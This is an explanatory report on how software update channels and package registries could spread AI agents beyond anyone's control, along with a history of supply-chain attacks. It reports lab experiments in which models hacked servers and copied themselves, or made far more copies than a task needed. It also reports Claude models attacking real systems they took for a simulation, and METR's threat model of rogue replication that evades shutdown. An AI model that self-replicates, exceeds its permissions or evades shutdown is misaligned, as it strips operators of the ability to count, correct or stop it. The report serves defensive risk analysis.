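# Software Update Channels and the Uncontrolled Spread of AI Agents

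## How software updates reach a machine, and what uncontrolled spread means

Most computers and phones install new program code every week, and their owners choose very little of it. A browser fetches a security fix overnight, a phone updates a dozen apps while it charges, and a company's server downloads the latest version of a component that a stranger maintains in their spare time. Each of these updates arrives through an update channel, which is the entire route by which new or changed software reaches machines that already trust its publisher. Update channels have done a great deal for computer security, because unpatched machines are easy targets and people are bad at patching by hand. They also give someone other than the owner standing permission to run code on the machine.

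Attackers have abused that permission for years through supply-chain compromises, which reach victims through software they already trust. AI agents are newer, but they are also software, so an update channel can deliver them. An AI agent is, roughly, a language model that has tools and runs in a loop, so it can act as well as answer. Uncontrolled proliferation occurs when running copies spread beyond the point where any responsible party can count, update or stop them. Whether this could happen through trusted channels depends mostly on who controls each stage of delivery.

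### From a programmer's edit to a running program

When a programmer at a small company fixes a fault that makes its photo editor crash on certain files, the fix passes through six stages: source code, build, signing, publication, download and installation.

The people with write access to the source code decide what goes into it. Careful companies have a second person read every change, but many small projects don't. The accepted code goes to a build server, which turns it into the file that users will run and adds any outside components the program needs. Whoever configures the server decides what it does. The server cannot distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it processes both the same way.

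The company then attaches a cryptographic signature to the finished file, a step called code signing. Whoever holds the signing key decides which files get a signature. The signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but if someone tampered with the build before then, the tampered file still gets a valid signature.

To publish the file, someone has to upload it and mark it as the current release. This requires a publishing credential, which is the secret or account that lets someone release a new version under a trusted name. For open-source software, Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, names the usual forms: the account of a maintainer (the person who looks after a package), a publishing token that works like a password, or a short-lived credential that an automated release process obtains when needed. Short-lived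 credentials leave thieves less to steal, but they can also have flaws, such as the one Adebayo (2026) described in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, which affected the scheme run by npm, the main public store of JavaScript components. In every case the store checks the credential and not the person, so every later step treats whoever holds the credential as the publisher.

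At the download stage, the operators of the servers and of any mirrors, which are servers that hold copies of the originals, decide which file a given machine receives. Unless the machine checks a signature, the user depends on those operators' good faith. An updater program on the machine then fetches the new release and installs it. The user may have made the decision to install the software years earlier, and that decision was to accept a publisher's software in general, not any particular release. According to the updater manual of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a system-wide installation needs administrator rights at the start and runs silently after that.

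The industry specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) divides the same route more finely, into nine points between producer and user, and gives an example of a failure at each. In three of these examples, a contractor changed one project's source code to commit a theft, intruders altered the build at the software company SolarWinds, and someone used leaked credentials to upload a doctored file for the testing tool Codecov. The earlier an attacker tampers with the software, the more of the legitimate steps downstream help deliver the altered version, whether or not the attacker is human.

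### Four kinds of channel

Who handles an update depends on the channel. The table shows the usual arrangement for four kinds of channel, though individual stores and registries depart from it in places.

| Channel | Who may publish | Who checks a release | Do updates install without a person's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's own updater, such as Chrome's | The vendor | The vendor | Usually yes, after one consent at installation |
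| An operating-system or phone app store | Developers who have registered with the store | The store, with software and human reviewers | Usually yes, for apps already on the device |
| An open package registry, such as npm or PyPI | Anyone with an account | Mostly automatic scanners, plus outside researchers | Often yes in practice, where a project accepts a range of versions |
| A hub for AI models or agent skills | Usually anyone with an account | Mostly automatic scanners | It depends on the program that fetches the file |

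When a vendor runs its own updater, responsibility is easy to trace because one company writes, checks and ships the code. The weakness is that no outsider stands between that company and the machine. An app store puts a second company between them, but this delays updates and gives the store a good deal of power.

Open package registries, by contrast, let people publish software without a reviewer's approval. A package registry is a public store of software components that other programs install automatically; PyPI is the main one for Python. A student can publish a useful component in the afternoon and have users by the evening. The registries scan for malicious code, with mixed results. In September 2026, the security firm Aikido found a worm's code in four new npm releases, as Woollacott reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026). npm's scanning had missed the code even though researchers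 had already documented it.

Package registries deliver code only when a developer or a build server runs an install command. But developers commonly specify "version 4.2 or any later 4.x" rather than one exact release, so the next fresh installation can bring in code that was published ten minutes ago and that nobody on the project has looked at. Developers can prevent this by recording exact versions in a lock file, but then they have to remember to install security fixes.

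Hubs for models and skills are the newest of the four. They carry weights (the files of numbers that make up trained models) and skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. Downloading a model is often a deliberate act, but a program that requests a model by name alone may receive whatever its publisher uploaded most recently.

### One program, several hundred packages

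The photo editor's programmers wrote only part of its code. The rest comes from packages they named from a registry, and from other packages that those require. Programmers call all of these packages dependencies. A dependency is direct if the project names it itself, and indirect (or transitive) if another package brings it in.

Suppose the editor depends directly on 10 packages, each of those depends on 5 more, and each of these depends on another 5. The build then pulls in 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 packages, of which the company picked 10. In practice, many packages depend on the same popular few, so the number of distinct packages would be somewhat lower.

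The invented figures are close to real ones. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) reports medians of 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies for projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use npm. Including tools that only developers need raises the medians to 23 and 848. The number of direct dependencies varies between programming languages. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), npm projects name 30.9 packages directly on average, compared with 13.7 for projects that use Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, and 4.2 for those on PyPI. But a project with few direct dependencies can still have many indirect ones. Across 378,573 PyPI packages, *PyPitfall* (2025) found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones. The indirect figure counts a package again each time it appears in a dependency tree, so it overstates how many different publishers are involved.

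So the maintainer of a small, popular component can in effect publish code into thousands of programs whose developers may never have heard of it. Good practice by a program's own developers doesn't fix this. SLSA rates a program separately from its dependencies and has no level that covers both, so the photo editor could have the highest rating and still ship 300 unrated packages.

### What an AI agent consists of

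NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Others call that software the harness, and usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and decides when to stop. Here "harness" covers both, and means the ordinary program code that runs the model, gives it tools and stores its memory.

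The harness also limits what an agent can do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates two kinds of limit that people tend to confuse. A sandbox is an enforceable boundary around what the agent can reach, while permissions determine which actions it may take inside that boundary without asking. A sound sandbox may still include a route to a package registry, in which case only the permissions determine whether the agent can publish there without asking.

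For the question of spread, the definition of an agent should include its credentials as well as its model and harness. A model and a harness with no accounts can produce text and run code locally, but they can't release anything under a trusted name. If the agent uses a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's servers), it usually needs an account key to use the model at all.

People often protect these keys poorly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, describes long-lived keys that people leave unprotected in configuration files and logs, and notes that such a key doesn't prove who is using it. Many people also run agents locally under their own user accounts, which lets the agents impersonate them and act with broad access. This puts most office workers' documents and email at risk, and it can give an agent access to the publishing credential of a popular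 package's maintainer, even if nobody intended it.

### Counting, changing, stopping

Whether software has spread out of control depends on whether a responsible party, such as a vendor, a store or the administrator of the machines, can count the running copies, change them and stop them. Control through a criminal's private server does not meet these three tests.

A normal browser update passes all three tests, with some gaps. When Chrome's updater checks for a new version, it sends Google the current version, how long that version has been installed and whether the person has used the browser recently, according to Google's *How your data stays safe when you install and update Chrome*. This gives Google a running count of the copies in use. Google can change those copies by publishing a new release, and company administrators can remotely hold their machines at a chosen version or roll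 them back, as Google's *Chrome browser enterprise updates technical document* (2021) explains. Google has a little less control over stopping a release. It can withdraw a bad one and ship a replacement, but its support pages tell administrators that they can turn automatic updates off, and a machine with updates off will keep the bad release until someone intervenes.

If somebody removes the licence check and the updater from the photo editor and pirates it, the company cannot count the pirated copies, change them or switch them off. The pirated editor fails every test, but nobody fears it, because a person has to make each new copy and the program does nothing until somebody opens it. The tests therefore measure control rather than danger. Failing them is serious for agents because the copies act, and may be able to make more copies.

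A classic computer worm comes closer to uncontrolled spread. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, define a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. Outsiders can use network traffic to estimate the number of infected machines, but they can't get an exact count. No responsible party has a channel for updating the copies. Stopping them means cleaning machines one by one. Closing the security hole that let the worm in protects new machines but doesn't remove the worm from those already infected. Even the worm's author may be unable to recall it. The student who released the Morris worm in 1988 could not call it back once it had spread across the early internet.

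Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think a worm that carried its own small language model would be harder still to deal with, since it would have no central point to shut off and could work out unfamiliar devices for itself. They expect it would spread slowly, doubling over days. In their simulated network of eight machines, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models managed individual steps but not the whole sequence. In Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. These are fair criticisms of how much the trial proves, but they don't affect the point that such a worm would have no central point to shut off. A security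 expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case outside the laboratory in which anyone had done this with locally run language models.

Update channels fall between the browser and the worm in how well the spread of software can be tracked and controlled. A package registry can count downloads exactly, but it can't count running copies from them, because one build server may fetch the same package a thousand times and one download may be copied to a thousand machines. The registry can also withdraw a release, but doing so doesn't remove the copies already installed.

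### Three ways in

A human attacker could put an agent into an update channel by gaining control of a publishing credential, or of one of the earlier links, and releasing the agent inside software that people already trust. Criminals have spread ordinary malware this way many times, so the open questions are whether an agent would spread as easily and whether it would do anything that ordinary malware can't.

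An agent could also cause this without an attacker, by publishing software, perhaps including a copy of itself, because that looks like a useful step in its task. It would need a credential and a harness that lets it act without asking, but it would not need any wish to escape. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts how Claude models attacked real systems in a security exercise. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open, and the models treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was running these models without the extra safeguards it puts on its public products, so the episode is weak evidence about everyday use. It does show that an agent can harm real systems while following what it takes to be its instructions.

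In the remaining case, a legitimate vendor ships an agent through its normal channel and later loses control of it, without any break-in or misbehaving model. The company might go bankrupt and let its update servers lapse, lose its signing key, or find that thousands of customers have turned off updates and shared modified copies. The agent would have passed source review and store approval and carried a valid signature when it was released. SLSA covers tampering along the route, not what happens to a product afterwards. If the agent depends on a hosted model, the provider can still cut off its account, but if it carries its own weights, the copies keep running even when no one responsible for them is left.

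## What would have to travel: agent code, instructions or model weights

An agent that arrives through an update channel needs a model, but the release doesn't have to include one. The release could contain only a harness that calls a hosted model, only text files that tell an existing harness how to behave, or the model weights themselves. The smallest of these payloads is about one twenty-millionth the size of the largest, and the small ones are much easier for someone else to switch off.

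### How large a model is

The numbers in a weights file are called parameters, and the size of the file is roughly:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and often round the parameters to fewer bits afterwards, which saves space but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 GB. The table also lists upload times for a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second.

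| Cargo | Size | Upload time | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files that define one agent | About 50 KB | Under a second | Any machine with a harness and an account key |
| 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | 2 GB | 27 minutes | Most recent laptops |
| 14 billion parameters at 4 bits | 7 GB | About an hour and a half | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| 122 billion parameters at 8 bits | 122 GB | Just over a day | A server with two 80 GB AI chips |
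| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | About nine days | At least thirteen such chips |

In an update channel, the publisher uploads the file only once, and the vendor's or store's servers then do the copying.

Stores limit the size of what they carry. PyPI has long capped a single file at 100 MB by default, although projects can ask for more, so even the 2 GB model is twenty times too big. npm publishes no single limit, but a package of several gigabytes would stand out there. Apple has long capped iPhone apps at 4 GB, enough for the 2 GB model but not the 7 GB one. Google Play sets a much lower limit on an app's basic download but lets developers deliver large assets separately. These limits are a weak barrier because they apply only to what the store itself delivers, and many ordinary programs download a model from elsewhere when they first run.

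Memory is harder to get around. A running model takes up about as much memory as its file, plus working space for the text it is processing. An ordinary laptop has 8 or 16 GB of memory, which its other programs also need. A 7 GB model would fit in 16 GB, but the owner might well notice the slowdown.

### Agents that use a hosted model

An agent that calls a hosted model avoids nearly all of this. *Personality self-replicators* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, discusses agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Anyone can download OpenClaw, so a copy of an agent needs only the files specific to that agent, which the essay puts at about 50 KB. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes these as plain text files that set out the agent's personality, values and communication style. The agent reads its identity file at the start of every session.

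The essay calls an agent that spreads by copying these files a "personality self-replicator". In its harmless example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her account with a hosting company, and by morning there are two agents with the same instructions. Copying becomes a problem when the owner isn't paying attention or the agents run scams. None of this requires stealing a model. Eggsyntax credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. RepliBench covers both agents that use hosted models and agents that copy weights.

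An agent this small depends on other people's services. Every step it takes requires a call to the model's provider, using an account key that somebody pays for. If all the copies share one key, the provider can stop them by cancelling it. But if they use keys belonging to the owners of the machines they run on, the provider has to separate the agents' calls from the owners' ordinary use, which is much harder.

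The essay lists other places to intervene. A hosting company can shut down the server, payment firms can cut off the money, and security researchers may find a flaw in the harness. According to the essay, the main problem with relying on model providers is that an agent can switch to another provider, or to an open model that no provider controls. But in March 2026, when the essay appeared, only the most advanced models worked well as long-running agents, so a handful of companies could have stopped most of them. This protection weakens as open models improve.

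Switching models may also change the agent. Some evidence comes from *Persona self-replication experiment*, a forum post that deserves some caution because it carries the site's automated rejection notice. It describes how OpenAI responded to a wave of chatbot characters that persuaded users to spread the prompts that produced them. OpenAI retrained the model, sent suspicious conversations to a different one and finally removed the original from its chat service. The prompts are still online, but pasting them into another model doesn't reliably reproduce the character. In the post's experiment, retraining another company's model to adopt such a character shifted its scores only slightly when the prompt was absent.

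Money is a further problem for an agent without an owner. The essay points to free hosting and to early experiments in which some agents earned an income, though it acknowledges that many failed and that results are hard to tell from hype. In a trial described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the Claude model Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs. Personality self-replicators therefore look like a nuisance on the scale of computer viruses, a comparison the essay also makes. They are probably the easiest kind of agent to spread, but also among the easiest to stop as long as they depend on a few companies' models.

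### Models that already arrive by update

Model weights can run without a provider once they are on a machine, and ordinary updaters already deliver them. Google has offered Gemini Nano, a small language model, in its Chrome browser since 2024. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome installs and updates the model. When a website or browser feature first needs it, Chrome measures the machine's graphics performance and chooses a larger version (about 4 billion parameters) or a smaller one (about 2 billion). Some machines without a fast enough graphics chip can run the model on the main processor, and Chrome doesn't download it to machines that can't run it either way. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts. If there is one, Chrome downloads the whole file in the background and switches to it while the browser is running.

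Chrome also deletes the model without asking if disk space runs low, if a company's administrator disables the feature, or if the machine hasn't met the other conditions for 30 days. This can happen while a website is using the model.

According to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026), the installed model takes up about 4 GB, but Chrome downloads it only if the machine has an unmetered connection and about 20 GB free. That is a lot of free space for a laptop with a 128 GB drive. The formula gives only 2 GB for 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so Chrome's file must either use more bits per parameter or contain more than the weights.

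Many users didn't know the file was there. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff describes finding it in a Chrome profile that only an automated test had ever used. His Mac's file records showed that the installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds, with nobody at the keyboard. He objected that Chrome installed the file without users' consent and downloaded it again when people deleted it. He thinks this breaks European privacy law. The reporter for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed the basic finding by locating the same file on their own Mac.

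In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), Google replied that the model supports security features such as scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud. It added that in February 2026 it had begun rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads. 9to5Google found the setting on a Windows machine but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. By August, Kerns was describing the setting as an ordinary switch in Chrome's system settings. Deleting the file by hand still doesn't stop Chrome from downloading it again.

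Apple has also shipped a model of about 3 billion parameters with its operating systems since 2024, and Microsoft delivers a small model called Phi Silica to some Windows PCs through Windows Update. Chipp.in reports that Microsoft, like Google, has raised its storage requirement for local AI.

Chrome's model does well on two of the three tests of control. Google can change the copies by publishing a new version, and it can stop most of them through the browser. But Google doesn't publish how many devices have the model, so Hanff's range of 100 million to a billion is his own illustration. Google can't use these controls on a copy that somebody moves out of Chrome's folder, but people can already download open models of similar size.

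Gemini Nano is also not an agent, because Chrome installs its weights without a harness that would let it publish files or use accounts. But the security firm TrendAI warns in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that any secure website can run the model without a consent prompt or a limit on use. Software that can call a model already on the machine doesn't have to bring its own, so the size of the weights is a weaker defence than the table suggests. The remaining defence is that a model this small makes a poor agent, as Zhou and Freeman's worm trial suggested.

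### The Palisade experiment

Larger models have copied themselves between machines in a laboratory. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested whether an agent could break into another computer, install a model and a harness there, and get the copy to answer (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The paper's success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column below counts those refusals as failures.

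| Model | Working copies, refusals left out | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

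The relevant column depends on the threat. Refusals offer some protection against a casual user but much less against a determined attacker, who can try again or retrain an open model until it stops refusing.

Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. Outsiders have no access to the weights of the Claude and GPT models, so the researchers had those models install Qwen's instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break in and set up a model, not whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

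In a separate run, the researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. Without human help, each copy broke into the next server and started a new copy there. Three new copies were running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers ended the experiment.

The test conditions favoured the models. The researchers told them to replicate and let them act without approval, and each target had one easy weakness and no other defences. The open models also needed data-centre hardware. The 27-billion-parameter model ran on a chip with 80 GB of memory, five times as much as a good laptop has. The results are good evidence that current models can carry out the whole sequence, but not a reliable guide to how often they would succeed against a defended network.

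The low success rates also limit spread, because a population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one other. The success rate for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 9% at the second computer in a chain and 6% at the third. At 6%, each copy would need about 17 targets as weak as these to replace itself. An update channel would remove the need to break into each machine separately, because one accepted release reaches every machine that trusts the publisher. However, most of those machines couldn't run a 122-billion-parameter model.

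Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the size of the model weights would also make a transfer easier to detect. The weight file in the Palisade study was about 119 GB, and moving that much data around a monitored company network tends to attract attention. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. He is probably right about the near term. But size is less likely to expose small models, since many people who received Chrome's 4 GB downloads didn't notice them.

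### Making copies and keeping them running

An agent that can copy itself isn't necessarily a lasting threat, since an administrator may soon delete the copies. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should distinguish an agent's ability to copy itself from its tendency to do so too much. They put 21 models in charge of a simulated online service and never told them to replicate. In one task, the service slowed under heavy demand, and the sensible response was to start a few more copies and then stop.

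Two models that looked identical on ability behaved very differently. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten of their trials. Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded what the task needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time. The researchers' risk score reflects this by multiplying the rate of successful replication by a measure of excess:

risk = replication rate × (½ × share of trials with too many copies + ½ × total copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1)

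Telling the models not to use more of the system's resources reduced replication in only some of them. The replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% to 20%, but one version of Qwen3-32b still replicated in 90% of trials, so such an instruction is not a dependable control. The copying wasted resources but was easy to stop, because the copies ran on a managed cluster whose administrator could list and delete them.

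The idea of AI copies that nobody can stop draws heavily on the work of METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 it described a threat model called rogue replication, in which agents acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that agents would need to be able to complete tasks that take a person weeks to do this. At the time, GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the danger seemed some way off.

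That gap has since narrowed unevenly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents can now finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to check. They remain much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent will do, which are the skills an escaped agent would need. The same document summarises METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible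 within months.

A rogue agent inside a company would also have trouble taking the company's best model with it. 80,000 Hours reported that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to their weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Such rules don't protect open weights, which anyone may download.

Companies have given replication less weight in their policies as models have got better at it. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but later removed it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

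METR's more reassuring finding depends on the agents being in a company's own data centre, where the company controls the machines, the logs and the bills. If the same agents spread through a public package registry, their copies would run on machines belonging to thousands of unconnected owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that in such an open environment no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere, even though the copies' actions would still be attributable to the organisation that first deployed them.

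## How update systems and package registries have been compromised

Spies and criminals have often broken into one software publisher to reach everyone who trusts it. The malware they delivered contained no AI, but an AI agent would have to travel by the same routes, so these attacks are a good guide to how far unwanted code spreads and how long it goes unnoticed.

### Three vendors that shipped malware to their own customers

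In 2017 most companies that paid tax in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a small family firm. Intruders took control of the firm's update servers and added a backdoor (a hidden way into a machine) to three updates, the first on 14 April. On 27 June they used it to send out NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom could not recover victims' files. NotPetya spread by itself within office networks, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that many machines still had, and it reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, and the US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

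By then the backdoor had been circulating for 74 days without a public warning. The security firm ESET found it only afterwards, by tracing the damage on wrecked machines back to the updates. ESET also found that the backdoor reported each company's official registration number, so the attackers could tell which companies they had reached and could have chosen among them, but NotPetya hit them all.

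CCleaner, a free program for clearing leftover files off Windows PCs, was compromised at the build stage. Intruders entered the network of its maker, Piriform, in March 2017, a few months before the antivirus company Avast bought it. From 15 August to 12 September, the official download contained their malware and carried a valid signature. About 2.27 million people installed the infected version. Neither Piriform nor Avast noticed the malware. The security firm Morphisec found it after its product blocked CCleaner on customers' machines, and researchers at Cisco found it independently a day later.

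Each affected PC sent the attackers a short description of itself, and they used these descriptions to choose which PCs would receive a second, more capable program. Avast eventually counted 40 machines that had received it, mostly at technology and telecommunications companies.

Intruders broke into SolarWinds in 2019. Large organisations use the company's Orion software to monitor their networks, which gives it a view of nearly everything on them. The intruders spent that autumn testing whether they could slip harmless changes into a release. When nobody noticed, they added a backdoor. They inserted it while the build server was assembling the program, so reading the company's source code would not have revealed it. Customers could download the altered version from 26 March 2020, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 installed it.

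The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the compromise. After noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account, it investigated the theft of its testing tools and traced the break-in to Orion. It told SolarWinds on 12 December, 261 days after the first altered release. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

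The backdoor had to contact a particular internet domain for instructions, so FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took over the domain and used it to switch off the remaining copies. This did not remove any other backdoors the intruders had already installed.

### 3CX and XZ Utils

3CX makes a phone app for offices and claimed to have 600,000 companies as customers. In March 2023, its Windows and Mac updates contained malware. Customers' security software began raising alarms on 22 March, but some customers on the company's forum thought they were false alarms. That was a reasonable guess, because the update was signed and came from a supplier they knew. The security firm CrowdStrike warned the public a week later.

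Investigators from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, traced the break-in to another company's software. A 3CX employee had installed a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer. Its maker, Trading Technologies, had retired the program in 2020 but left it on its website, where attackers had replaced it with an altered copy. They used that copy to steal the employee's work login, then used the login to reach the build systems for 3CX's product, which hundreds of thousands of companies used. Mandiant linked the attackers to North Korea and had not previously seen one supply-chain compromise lead to another.

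An attacker compromised XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools found on almost every Linux system, without stealing a credential. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two of them, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers.

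Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. By then, only test versions and a few fast-moving editions of Linux included the bad code. Major new releases of Fedora and Ubuntu were less than a month away.

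Jia Tan's identity is still unknown, as is the number of people behind the name. Whoever it was spent more than two years doing competent programming work to gain one maintainer's trust. Coding agents are now good at making small, useful fixes, so gaining trust this way would take much less effort today.

### Packages that publish themselves

In all five of those attacks, people chose the publisher and prepared the malicious release. In September 2025, a program on npm that became known as Shai-Hulud began doing both.

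CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how a worm spread through npm packages. npm allowed packages to run a script during installation, so a developer who installed an infected package also ran the worm. It searched the machine for passwords and account keys and sent them to the attacker. If it found a publishing credential, it logged in to npm as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and released them as new versions. When other people installed those versions, the worm ran the same search on their machines.

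As with the copies in Palisade's experiment, growth depends on each captured publisher leading to more than one other:

new publishers = installations before removal × share of those machines with a usable publishing credential

Suppose 1,000 machines install a publisher's infected packages before the registry removes them, and one machine in 250 holds a credential that the worm can use and hasn't already stolen. The worm then spreads to four new publishers. If only one machine in 2,000 holds such a credential, each infected publisher leads to only half a new one on average, and the worm dies out. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why registries have worked both to remove bad releases faster and to leave fewer credentials on developers' machines.

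GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, learned of Shai-Hulud on 14 September. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that showed known signs of the worm. The block exploited a weakness in the worm's design, since every copy had to pass through one company's servers to reach its next victim. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, records that GitHub said in October it had resolved the incident.

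A second version appeared on 24 November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes it as harder to detect and better adapted to build servers. This version raised each infected package's version number slightly, so the release looked like a routine fix. GitHub also warned that the attackers were holding back some stolen credentials, which would let them start again weeks or months later.

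Two companies have published detailed accounts of that day. At Postman, which makes tools for testing software interfaces, an automated build ran at 9 p.m. Pacific time without a lock file to block new releases. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, the build fetched an infected component and had access to a credential that could publish many of Postman's packages. Within fifteen minutes the worm had released three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Staff noticed the odd releases about three hours later and cancelled the credential within half an hour.

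Removing the packages took longer. Postman withdrew 13 of them a little over five hours after the build, but npm's rules stopped it from withdrawing the other four because other public packages depended on them. npm adopted rules of this kind after a developer withdrew a tiny package in 2016 and broke software builds around the world. npm's support staff removed the last four packages nearly 11 hours after the build, although the post-mortem gives the exposure as about six hours.

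The other account comes from Trigger.dev, which makes software for running background jobs. One of its engineers installed an infected package that evening, about 16 hours after the wave began by the company's account. The worm took the engineer's GitHub login. But the laptop held no publishing credential, and the company required a second login step for publishing anyway, so the worm released no packages and the machine contributed zero in the formula.

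The infection also came about two and a half hours after the last new infected release that Datadog Security Labs saw, which was published at 6 p.m. UTC. Copies already published were still dangerous after the worm was stopped from publishing more. From public evidence, Datadog estimated that the worm had taken data from at least 500 GitHub users in 150 organisations. Trigger.dev puts the number of infected packages at over 500, and the security firm Mondoo puts it at 796.

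npm then began cancelling the credentials that the worm depended on. By Mondoo's account, it revoked its oldest type of publishing token on 9 December 2025. After another wave in May 2026, VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports, npm cancelled every token that could publish without a second login step, which broke some projects' automated releases until their maintainers replaced them.

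GitHub made further changes that spring and summer. It froze important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address, offered maintainers an extra approval step before a release goes public, and turned off installation scripts by default in version 12 of the npm client. These measures are sensible, but maintainers had to opt in to the approval step and developers had to install the new version, and many hadn't done so by August.

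### ChainDrop

Keyv is a small software package for storing data. It is downloaded more than 150 million times a week, mostly because other packages require it. At 09:02 UTC on 4 August 2026, someone using the account of its maintainer, Jared Wray, added a descendant of Shai-Hulud to the source code. The project's own automated process built and released the result at 09:35, with a valid signed record of its origin. Microsoft thinks the attacker had stolen Wray's credentials, but the security firm Cycode says it is unconfirmed how the attacker got into his account.

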